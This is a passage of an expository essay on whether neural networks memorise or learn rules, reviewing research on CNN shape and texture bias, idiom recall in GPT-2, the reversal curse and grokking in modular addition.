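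Reading a memory also requires addresses, which specify where each piece of information is. An address lets a system separate a variable from its value. "Distance to the food" can refer to one place in memory, and when the number there changes from 10 metres to 50, every procedure that uses the distance will use the new number. A network that has learned to respond as if the food were 10 metres away doesn't store that number separately, so changing it means retraining the responses that depend on it.

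Gallistel (2020), in *The physical basis of memory*, argues that stored facts must also be available for uses that nobody foresaw. Someone whose spouse asks them to pick up the dry cleaning before collecting the children can combine what they know about their work, the traffic, the parking and the nursery's closing time, though they learned none of it for that purpose. A bare association would not be enough, because you cannot infer anything about JA or BP from knowing only that some people associate them, whereas knowing that JA is BP's former wife lets you infer that JA is not a town or a solvent.

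Researchers dispute how much this proves about the brain. The review *challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010) accuses Gallistel and King of attacking a straw man, since most cognitive neuroscientists believe in representations, and says it is not at all clear that known neural mechanisms are too weak. *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant* accepts something like Gallistel's conclusion for sophisticated thinking, but defends neural network models of simpler abilities. Ants return to their nest by keeping a running total of their movements, which Gallistel thinks requires a read/write memory. Shea leaves open whether the mathematical version of the argument applies to trained networks. He gives more weight to the fact that engineers improved networks by adding readable memories.

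One such improvement was in programs that learn to play video games. The program stores each situation it encounters, such as an arrangement of pixels on the screen, together with the reward that followed. It then estimates the value of a new situation by comparing it with the stored ones and averaging their rewards, giving closer matches more weight. If three stored situations led to rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimated value is 0.7. This step is non-content-specific because the calculation is the same whatever the pictures show.

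A program that stores episodes can learn from a single one, because it adds an entry without disturbing the others. A basic network has to adjust weights that its old responses also depend on. Since the right responses to old inputs don't help much in predicting the right responses to new ones, the adjustment can ruin what the network learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The network also needs many examples, but once trained it is fast, because each step goes straight from an input to an output. The program that stores episodes gets slower as it adds more, because it has more to search.

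People who reason with concepts face a harder version of this search, because they can combine almost any thought with any other and have to find the few combinations that are relevant. Shea does not claim to solve this problem. He argues that human thought benefits from both kinds of step, because experience takes us quickly from the sight of an animal to the thought that it is a cat, and we can then use that thought in an argument of any form.

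A network with a readable memory may still compute only in content-specific steps. The LSTM, an older kind of network, can store information about past inputs, but according to Shea it treats this information as one more content-specific input. In transformers, attention uses queries and keys to retrieve values from earlier in the text. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) explains that separating keys from values lets the values preserve information accurately while the keys make the right item easy to find. But what the network does with the item after retrieving it could still depend on the item's content.

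### What a classifier's layers do

Image classifiers are a good place to look for content-specific steps because their task seems to require them. Most of the classifiers in the experiments below are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small sets of weights at every place in a picture, so weights that respond to a vertical edge in one corner will also respond to one in the middle.

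Shea relies on a 2015 paper by Güçlü and van Gerven, who compared such a network with the part of the human brain that recognises objects and reconstructed what the network's layers represent. Early layers represented contrast, blobs and edges, later layers represented contours, shapes and textures, and still later layers represented irregular patterns and parts of objects. This suggests that one arrangement of edges leads to one shape and a different arrangement to another, as "dog" leads to "barks". Shea calls the question empirical and treats this evidence as suggestive. Pictures of what each layer responds to do not show exactly how the network gets from one layer to the next, and the network could be using a common principle that the pictures do not reveal.

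One objection is that every layer follows a common principle, since it does the same arithmetic on images of trains and cherries. A CNN also uses the same weights across the whole image. On this view, nothing in a network is content-specific.

Shea replies that this describes the network at the wrong level. His claim is about patterns of activation across a whole layer, because they represent edges, shapes and objects, and training adjusts how one pattern leads to another. The multiplications that carry out these steps are uniform, but so is the physics of the chip that performs them. If uniformity at a lower level were enough to make a step non-content-specific, every step in every physical system would qualify, and the distinction would be useless. A computer that looks up capital cities in a table fetches every entry with the same instructions, but the entry for France gives no information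 about what the entry for Peru should be.

He makes a similar point about convolution. A network that uses the same weights everywhere treats an edge alike wherever it appears, but it can still treat different patterns of edges differently. His reply removes the objection, but we need evidence about particular networks to establish that the steps between patterns are content-specific.

In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on pictures with randomly assigned labels. One photograph of a dog might have the label "lorry" and the next "frog". The networks learned to give almost every training picture its assigned label. No general principle connects such pictures with their labels, so the networks must have memorised the label for each picture, which could not help them label new ones. With ten equally common labels, a network would get about one new picture in ten right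 by luck.

This showed that an ordinary network can memorise a large set of arbitrary pairs, so success on the training set is not evidence of more than memorisation. When the labels are correct, pictures with the same label have a lot in common that a network can learn, so the result does not show that networks memorise in that case too.

### Generalising to new pictures

Another possible objection is that trained classifiers must have learned rules, because they correctly label photographs they have never seen. A memorised mapping could not do this if it were just a list of training pictures and their labels.

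A content-specific step can still cover a whole range of inputs. Shea describes training as linking regions of the space of possible inputs to outputs, so that "train" goes with a large region containing countless pictures that nobody has taken yet. A new picture of a train gets the right label if the network represents it as similar enough to the ones it learned from. The network doesn't need to store each region separately, because an early layer that detects edges can serve thousands of labels. This is one reason Shea does not regard the whole network as a lookup table. But generalising to new pictures of trains is still content-specific, just as it is when a person recognises a cat they have never met, because how the network treats trains is no guide to how it treats cherries.

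How far a classifier generalises depends on which similarities it has learned to use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues investigated this with pictures whose shape and texture conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects, ten from each of 16 categories such as "cat" and "bottle", and 48 pictures of textures such as elephant skin. All four CNNs in the main experiment had classified these originals correctly. They then used a program that redraws one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 combinations, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 icons, and the networks classified the same pictures.

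The researchers counted how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture. The measure of shape bias is

shape bias = shape matches / (shape matches + texture matches).

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They usually classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant, while people usually classified it as a cat.

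Both answers are content-specific. Going from elephant skin to "elephant" is no more a general rule than going from a cat's outline to "cat". The experiment tested which features the networks used and showed that they could label ordinary photographs as well as they did without using the features people rely on most.

The same researchers then made a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer helped identify the object. The table gives the percentage of new pictures for which the right label was among a network's top five guesses. BagNet-9 is a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot account for how distant parts of a picture fit together.

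| Network | Trained on | Ordinary pictures | Stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-9 | Ordinary | 70.0% | 1.4% |
| BagNet-9 | Stylised | 10.9% | 10.0% |

ResNet-50 generalised very well to new ordinary photographs but badly to stylised ones. Training it on stylised pictures improved its performance on them and raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%, so its architecture had not forced it to rely on texture. BagNet-9's results suggest why ordinary training led to that reliance: tiny patches contain enough information to identify most ImageNet pictures, so a network could lower its loss without learning much about overall shape.

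### What became of the texture bias

The conflict pictures became a standard test, and for several years many researchers considered it settled that CNNs prefer texture. More recent work has questioned the test. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows pictures in which the program did not separate shape cleanly from texture. The formula also has a weakness because it ignores answers that match neither. A network that matched the shape in 10 pictures and the texture in 10 would score 50%, the same as one that matched each in 600, even though the first matched neither in 1,260 of the 1,280 pictures.

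Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three further problems. The "texture" in the pictures often included colour and bits of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up local evidence had more texture than shape to use. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

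They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories, 20 human participants, and written category names instead of icons. They smoothed surfaces to weaken texture while keeping most edges. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and did the same with a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of what each achieved on the original pictures.

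| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older CNNs depended mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, and were not inherently biased towards texture. Training the same architecture better greatly reduced this dependence, and CLIP was the model most similar to people.

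The experiment removed a larger share of the shape than of the texture. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied heavily on texture could therefore have done fairly well on the smoothed pictures by using the texture that remained. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The researchers acknowledge that their methods only reduce each kind of information and can introduce artefacts. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that CNNs have a fixed preference for texture, but weaker reason to conclude from the size of the drops in performance that they rely more on local shape than on texture.

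In both sets of experiments, training had a large effect on which features a classifier used. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images and found that it relied more on colour for medical images and more on texture for aerial and satellite images. This is what one would expect of a content-specific mapping, which is only as good as the links between particular features and labels in its training data.

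### Same or different

A content-specific mapping cannot do some visual tasks well. One such task is judging whether two shapes in a picture are the same, regardless of which shapes they are. With 1,000 possible shapes, there are a million ordered pairs, and learning that two stars count as "same" does not help with two hexagons unless the network has learned to compare shapes. A procedure that compares any two shapes would work for all of these pairs and for new shapes. The task therefore tests whether a network has learned something non-content-specific.

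*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes how Stabinger and colleagues tested CNNs in 2016 on 23 visual tasks, devised in 2011, in which the answer depends on relations between shapes. Architectures that were very successful at classifying objects largely failed. Later CNNs did well on same-different problems that resembled their training examples, but their performance dropped significantly when Puebla and Bowers (2022) gave them problems that looked substantially different, even though the relation was the same. These networks had apparently learned what "same" looks like in certain pictures rather than a comparison they could apply to any two shapes.

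The drop alone does not prove this. A network could have a general procedure for comparing shapes and still get the comparison wrong because it fails to recognise unfamiliar shapes. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to look inside the network or check separately that it could recognise the new shapes.

These failures don't show that CNNs are incapable of learning the relation. The 2025 paper argues that they can learn it through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many different tasks to get better at learning new ones. This training discourages solutions that work for only one set of pictures, because the network keeps encountering others.

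A network's architecture also affects how well it generalises. In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) tested four networks on abstract relations, such as whether a shape or colour stays constant. They observe that people and other animals readily extend such relations to new cases, while neural networks struggle. The Scattering Compositional Learner generalised best of the four and came closest to human behaviour, ahead of ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer (a transformer applied to images).

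## What happens inside a language model when it completes an idiom?

A language model that completes "every cloud has a silver" with "lining" may be recalling the phrase, but the right word alone doesn't prove it. To study recall inside a model, researchers first need phrases that it could hardly complete without recalling them. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, argue that many idioms are like this. They describe their method as the first for studying how transformers recall memorised sequences. Earlier, in *Generation of idioms in a simple recurrent network architecture*, Takac, Knott and Benuskova (2010) trained an older kind of network, with only 30 hidden units, on an artificial language. It produced idioms through the same general sequencing mechanism as ordinary sentences, so a network doesn't need a separate mechanism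 for fixed phrases.

### Phrases that a model has to remember

Most unfinished sentences can continue in several ways. "To get there fast, you can take this" could be followed by "road", "train" or "advice", and a general knowledge of English is enough to come up with any of them. Haviv and colleagues wanted phrases that have only one right continuation, whatever the surrounding text, and whose ending can't be guessed from part of the phrase. "Crying over spilt" meets both criteria, because someone who didn't know the idiom could guess wine or water as easily as milk. "It's raining cats and" fails the second, because "dogs" is easy to guess from "cats" alone. If a model correctly completes a phrase that meets both criteria, it has very probably recalled it.

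They collected English idioms from four sources and removed those with fewer than four words, since "break a" can end in "promise" as well as "leg". They then gave fragments of each idiom to four language models and removed any idiom whose last word at least three models produced from a fragment. Finally, they removed idioms whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier word in the idiom. These rules excluded 55.7% of the collection, mostly for being too short, and left 814 idioms, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill".

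The researchers tested two sizes of GPT-2, which predicts the next token from the text before it, and two sizes of BERT, which fills in a missing word using the text on both sides.

| Model | Layers | Idioms completed | Share of the 814 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 364 | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 392 | 48.2% |
| BERT base | 12 | 230 | 28.3% |
| BERT large | 24 | 305 | 37.5% |

The study treated the idioms that each model completed correctly as memorised, and compared them with the idioms that model got wrong and with short sequences from Wikipedia. The comparison is imperfect because a model could partly remember an idiom and still get it wrong.

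### How the last word rises through the layers

A transformer turns the numbers at a position into token scores only after its last layer. Haviv and colleagues applied the same conversion after every layer, as if the model had stopped there:

p(layer) = softmax(E h(layer))

Here h(layer) is the list of numbers that the layer outputs at the position, and E is the table the model uses to turn such numbers into scores. At each layer, they recorded the probability of the token the model finally output and its rank among the roughly 50,000 tokens GPT-2 can produce (30,000 for BERT).

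In GPT-2 medium, the token the model eventually chose started at an average rank of about 6,000 for memorised idioms and about 3,000 for the other texts. For memorised idioms, it then climbed almost to the top while its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 large, the climb lasted until layer 20, when the probability was still below 0.1. The probability rose steeply only after the climb, ending above 0.6 in all four models. Haviv and colleagues call these two phases candidate promotion and confidence boosting. For the other texts, the phases were much less distinct and the probability ended at around 0.2. Haviv and colleagues suggest that memorised endings start further down the ranking because early layers often promote a word that commonly follows the previous one, which doesn't help when the ending depends on the whole phrase.

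Individual idioms varied widely around these averages. In GPT-2 medium, the final word of 55% of the memorised idioms already ranked near the top at the start, so the long climb came mainly from the rest. One would also expect a high final probability for any phrase with only one right ending. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell memorised idioms from the others, a task where guessing would be right half the time. For GPT-2 medium, a classifier that used the probabilities at every layer was right 84.6% of the time, and one that used only the final probability was right 79.5%. For GPT-2 large, the figures were 84.0% and 83.3%. The probabilities at earlier layers therefore added little information about memorisation beyond the final probability.

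### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Haviv and colleagues also intervened in the feed-forward parts of the network. They relied on a proposal that Geva and colleagues made in 2021, that these parts work as key-value memories. A feed-forward part compares the numbers at a position, h, with thousands of stored lists called keys. Each key has a value, which is another stored list. The network multiplies each value by the strength of the match with its key and adds up the results:

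FFN(h) = f(h · k₁) v₁ + f(h · k₂) v₂ + …

The product h · k is larger the better h matches the key, and in the simplest version f turns negative numbers into zero. If h · k is 4 for one key and −1 for another, the network adds four times the first key's value and none of the second's. If the first key matches texts like "every cloud has a silver", and its value raises the score of "lining", the network has in effect looked up the ending. In real networks, however, according to Geva and colleagues, a value may raise the scores of a whole class of words, such as past-tense verbs, and many key-value pairs contribute to each prediction.

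Attention computes its keys and values from the current text, whereas these are part of the weights. They partly answer Gallistel's complaint that a network cannot read its own weights, because when an input matches a key, the stored value becomes part of the activations, and later layers can use it. But the network cannot add an entry while it processes a text, and it can retrieve a value only when an input matches its key.

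Haviv and colleagues tested the intervention on 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorised. In up to three neighbouring layers at a time, they set to zero either the ten largest of each layer's 4,096 contributions or all the others. Removing all but the ten largest from the first layer changed the answer for every idiom. The effect became much smaller over the first ten layers. Interventions in the upper layers rarely changed the answer, though they could make it less probable. The researchers conclude that the model retrieves memorised phrases in its early layers.

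The experiment shows that recall depends on the early layers, but it is weaker evidence that idioms are stored there. The researchers intervened only on memorised idioms, and removing almost all of the first feed-forward part's output would probably also spoil most ordinary predictions, since every later layer builds on it.

### From phrases to facts

Haviv and colleagues repeated the analysis with 17,855 factual statements, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is French", from a set that excludes facts a model could guess from a name. GPT-2 medium completed only 786 of them correctly. For these, the answer again became the top-ranked token before it gained most of its probability, which happened from about layer 16. But in the last two layers its average probability fell from 0.62 to 0.21, which didn't happen with idioms. It probably fell because a factual statement often has several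 acceptable endings. In 82 of the 100 cases the researchers checked by hand, the model's top five tokens included more than one correct continuation.

Recalling a fact also differs from recalling a phrase because a fact is not tied to one wording. A model that has learned that Kuwait is in Asia should be able to state this in many different sentences, whereas an idiom can hardly be reworded. Recalling a fact is still content-specific in Shea's sense, like looking up a capital city in a table.

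### Removing the weights behind recitation

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for memorisation in a model's weights. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorised passage, it is high in some directions, because a small change to the weights can ruin exact recall. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 5 for every text. The first averages 0.1 and the second 5. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss is therefore flatter in the directions used for memorised passages than in those used by many texts.

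The full table of curvatures for a large model would be too big to compute. Merullo and colleagues estimated it for each weight matrix from two much smaller tables:

A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ

Here a is the list of activations that enter the matrix, and g is the slope of the loss with respect to each of the matrix's outputs. The tables A and G each have characteristic directions, called eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue that measures its strength. Pairing an eigenvector of G with one of A gives a component of the weight matrix, and the product of their eigenvalues approximates its curvature. The researchers ranked the components by curvature, kept the top ones that together made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero. They needed to know which passages the model had memorised only when choosing which layers to edit.

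Researchers edited layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on passages that it could previously continue word for word for 48 tokens. After the edit, the share it continued exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For famous quotations, where only the last eight tokens had to match, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

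The result was even clearer in an image classifier. The researchers had trained it with random labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but only for 10% of the pictures. The edit reduced the share of these pictures that received their memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier now gave 66.5% of them their true labels, which it had never seen paired with those pictures. The memorised labels had evidently been hiding a general ability to recognise the objects.

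The edit to OLMo-2 was effective in late layers, whereas interfering with the late layers of GPT-2 rarely changed the end of an idiom. This may be partly because reciting a passage is a harder test than producing one word. If each token had an independent 93% chance of being recalled correctly after the edit, a 48-token passage would be recited intact only about 3% of the time (0.93⁴⁸ ≈ 0.03). But the result for quotations would require a chance of only about 80% per token (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17), so length does not fully explain the difference. The interventions also differed. Still, the edit gives some reason to doubt that recall in larger models depends mainly on early layers.

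Merullo and colleagues then measured how well the edited model did other tasks.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics involving arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model named countries' largest cities about as well as the original did, but its accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Texts mention the first relation more often than the second. In one arithmetic problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

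Merullo and colleagues say their results don't establish that language models memorise arithmetic. Low average curvature means that few texts depend on a component, so a precise procedure for adding any two numbers could also have low curvature if few texts contain sums.

The high figure for logic also needs some care, because it measures only whether final answers are correct. One example that the researchers present as an improvement is the expression "False or not (True) and False". The edited model correctly answered "False" but made two mistakes on the way. It wrongly grouped the expression as "(False or not (True)) and False", which is false whatever the first part comes to, and it evaluated that first part as true.

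### Completing an idiom and understanding it

Someone can know that "lining" comes after "every cloud has a silver" without knowing that the saying is about finding some good in a misfortune. A person learning English may understand the saying without being able to finish it. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, tested these abilities separately with a collection of 64,660 idioms in six languages. To test memory, they asked models for the last word, as Haviv and colleagues had done. To test understanding, they asked models to choose each idiom's meaning from five options. They asked three times, with the options in a different order each time, and counted only idioms that a model got right every time. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

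The table shows how often models chose the right meaning of English idioms.

| Model | Idioms it could complete | Idioms it could not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 86.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 90.4% |

The models were more likely to understand an idiom if they could complete it, but they also understood most of the idioms they couldn't complete. The gap between completion and understanding was larger in Korean, where GPT-4o completed only 26.1% of the idioms in the memory test but chose the right meaning for 72.7% of the full set.

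Kim and colleagues conclude that models partly remember what idioms mean and partly work it out. One reason they give is that models did better on idioms whose meanings the models themselves rated as easier to infer from the words. But the models saw the meaning when they gave these ratings, and a model may rate a meaning as easier to infer if it has already learned it. A model could also have learned an idiom's definition from a dictionary without being able to finish the idiom, in which case it would still be choosing the meaning by recall.

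Other results are better evidence that models work out some meanings. Every model did better when the idiom appeared in an example sentence, with the largest gains in Korean and Turkish. QwQ, a version of Qwen trained to reason at length, did better in all six languages when it reasoned before answering. Telling the ordinary Qwen model to think step by step was less reliable, and it made the English, German, Chinese and Arabic results worse when the instruction was in the idiom's own language.

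### Facts that work in only one direction

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film can normally answer when asked who directed that film. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether language models can do the same. They trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about fictitious people, each in 30 different wordings. Some facts always began with the name, and others with the description.

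| Order during training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When researchers gave the model a description that had always followed a name in training, the right name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models and more data did not help. Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The celebrity result is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often each order had appeared in GPT-4's training data.

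The problem disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Given "A is B", GPT-4 can easily conclude that B is A. So the model can reverse a statement, but it does not do so with facts it learned during training.

The way training works suggests why. When the model trains on "Daphne Barrington is the director of", the loss depends on how well it predicts the description from the name, not on how well it could predict the name from the description. In terms of key-value memories, training creates an entry whose key matches the name, but none whose key matches the description. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes a 2024 mathematical result about a simplified one-layer model. In that model, training on "A is B" strengthens the weight from A to B but not the weight from B to A. The probability of the forward answer approaches 1, while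 that of the reverse answer never exceeds chance.

### Ways round the reversal curse

Later studies found that the failure depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six models on similar facts and also tested them with four-option multiple-choice questions. After learning facts that began with the name, LLaMA3-8B produced the right name from a description only 2.7% of the time but picked it from the options 78.3% of the time. After learning facts that began with the description, it produced the name 86.1% of the time but picked it from the options only 31.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

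Lin and colleagues attribute both results to models' tendency to start from names. When they asked models to write down the relevant fact before choosing an option, the fact usually began with a name. A model that has learned facts beginning with names can take each name among the options, recall the description that goes with it and check whether it matches the question. This would give the right answer without any link from the description to the name.

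The training method matters too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved models' performance on reversals by also training them on text with its word order reversed, except within names and other chosen phrases.

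*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model trained to restore hidden parts of sentences. After this training, BERT-Large scored 86.4% on reversed facts about fictional celebrities, and Gemma-3, which normally predicts the next token, scored 45.0%. Both scored 0% when the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for. The activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse, and a simple classifier detected no distinctive relation between the two that a general operation for reversing facts might have left. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated operation remains possible, but the results suggest that the models stored each fact twice, once for each direction.

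In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) improved a model's answers to reversed questions without training it on the reversed facts. They added training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with 1 billion weights then answered 50% of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

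A simplified case with one couple shows how such empty sentences could help. Imagine a table of weights from inputs to outputs. The fact that Alice's husband is Bob requires a weight from Alice to Bob, and the added sentences require weights from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Set these three to 1 and call the remaining weight x:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Output: Alice** | 1 | x |
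| **Output: Bob** | 1 | 1 |

In the model that Ma and colleagues analyse, gradient descent favours tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when the rows resemble each other. As x rises from 0 to 1, this table's nuclear norm, √(x² − 2x + 5), falls from about 2.24 to 2, so training favours a link from Bob to Alice that no sentence states. Without the added sentences, the smallest table that fits the fact has x = 0.

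Ma and colleagues' actual proof includes the words for the relations, and it assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". In their solution, as in this table, each couple gets its own reverse weight, although they describe the result as a step towards models that learn higher-level rules. Training has generalised, since it produced links that were not in the data, but those links are still content-specific.

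### Do learned links run both ways?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend the symmetry of associative links partly by suggesting that people practise recalling only the second word of each pair. A language model trained on "A is B" likewise practises predicting only B. In the one-layer model, however, this practice creates the link. The weights from A to B and from B to A are separate, and training raises only the first, so there is no two-way link for one-sided practice to obscure. The evidence for larger models is less direct, but Berglund and colleagues cite work in which editing a fact in one direction did not change it in the other.

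These results show that a link can have a direction even if a system learned it only from words that occurred together. Anyone who defines association as symmetric must therefore say that much of what language models recall is not associative, even when it involves no rule. The results do not refute a claim about human associations. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's.

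Coda-Forno and colleagues' results also raise a problem for testing the claim in people. Their models could answer in both directions, apparently by using two separate one-way entries. Someone who thinks of pepper on hearing "salt", and of salt on hearing "pepper", might likewise have two links rather than one symmetric link.

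## Can training replace memorised pairs with a rule?

Each reverse link in Ma and colleagues' model concerned one couple, so the links did not amount to a rule. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a large language model has learned a rule, because nobody can check all its training data. They therefore train small networks from scratch on tasks where they know every training item and the exact rule behind the answers.

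### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The researchers used 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs for training, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 70 comes after 69.

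The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking", and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the trained network turned each number into an angle. At a frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, A and B, which the network can do by multiplication:

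cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between its angle and the combined angle. For the right answer, the gap is zero, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

For 70 + 60 at frequency 14, the number 70 is at 76/113 of a turn, or 242.1°, because 14 × 70 = 980 = 8 × 113 + 76. Similarly, 60 is at 156.1°. The formula gives (−0.468)(−0.914) − (−0.884)(0.405) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2°, or 12/113 of a turn. The number 17 is at exactly that angle and scores 1, but 25 is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998, so one frequency hardly separates them. This network used five, and the table adds up their scores for three possible answers.

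| Frequency | 17 | 18 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

(The table counts all five frequencies equally, which the real network does only roughly.)

Interventions supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its predictions significantly worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been making the predictions worse.

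By Shea's test, the addition is non-content-specific, because anyone who knows how the network handles 70 + 60 also knows how it handles 5 + 9. But the addition works on angles that the network looks up in a small memorised table. That lookup is content-specific, because the network had to learn the angles for each of the 113 numbers and could do nothing with a token for which it had learned none.

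### How the rule takes over

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the final network used, they could look for them in earlier versions. They removed the five frequencies to see how well the network did on the training pairs without the rule, and removed everything else to see how well the rule did alone. They found three stages:

| Stage | Passes through the data | What happens |
|---|---|---|
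| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The network fits the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | The rule develops, but accuracy on new pairs stays low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution fades and accuracy on new pairs jumps |

The rule therefore formed well before test accuracy improved. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the rule's answers until cleanup removes it.

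The memorised solution fades because of weight decay, which keeps pulling all the weights towards zero during training. Once both solutions fit the training pairs, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights, which here is the rule. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. When the researchers supplied enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and accuracy on training and test pairs improved together. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same task in a simpler network without attention. It attributes the appearance of these frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage.

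Shea's argument allows for this kind of replacement, because a separate mechanism developed alongside the memorised mapping and eventually made it unnecessary.

The network gives the same answers on the training pairs after 1,400 passes as after 14,000, so researchers have to test it on the other 8,900 or so pairs to see a difference in its answers. A network trained on all 12,769 pairs could answer every question from memory, so researchers would have to look inside it to tell whether it adds. Even networks that generalise may work in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for this task.

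### Joining facts and comparing them

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, looked for grokking in a task closer to reasoning, which was to combine two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They invented 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, 40,000 in all, and trained an eight-layer transformer on these facts and on many combinations of two. The model learned 5% of the facts individually but never saw them in a combination during training.

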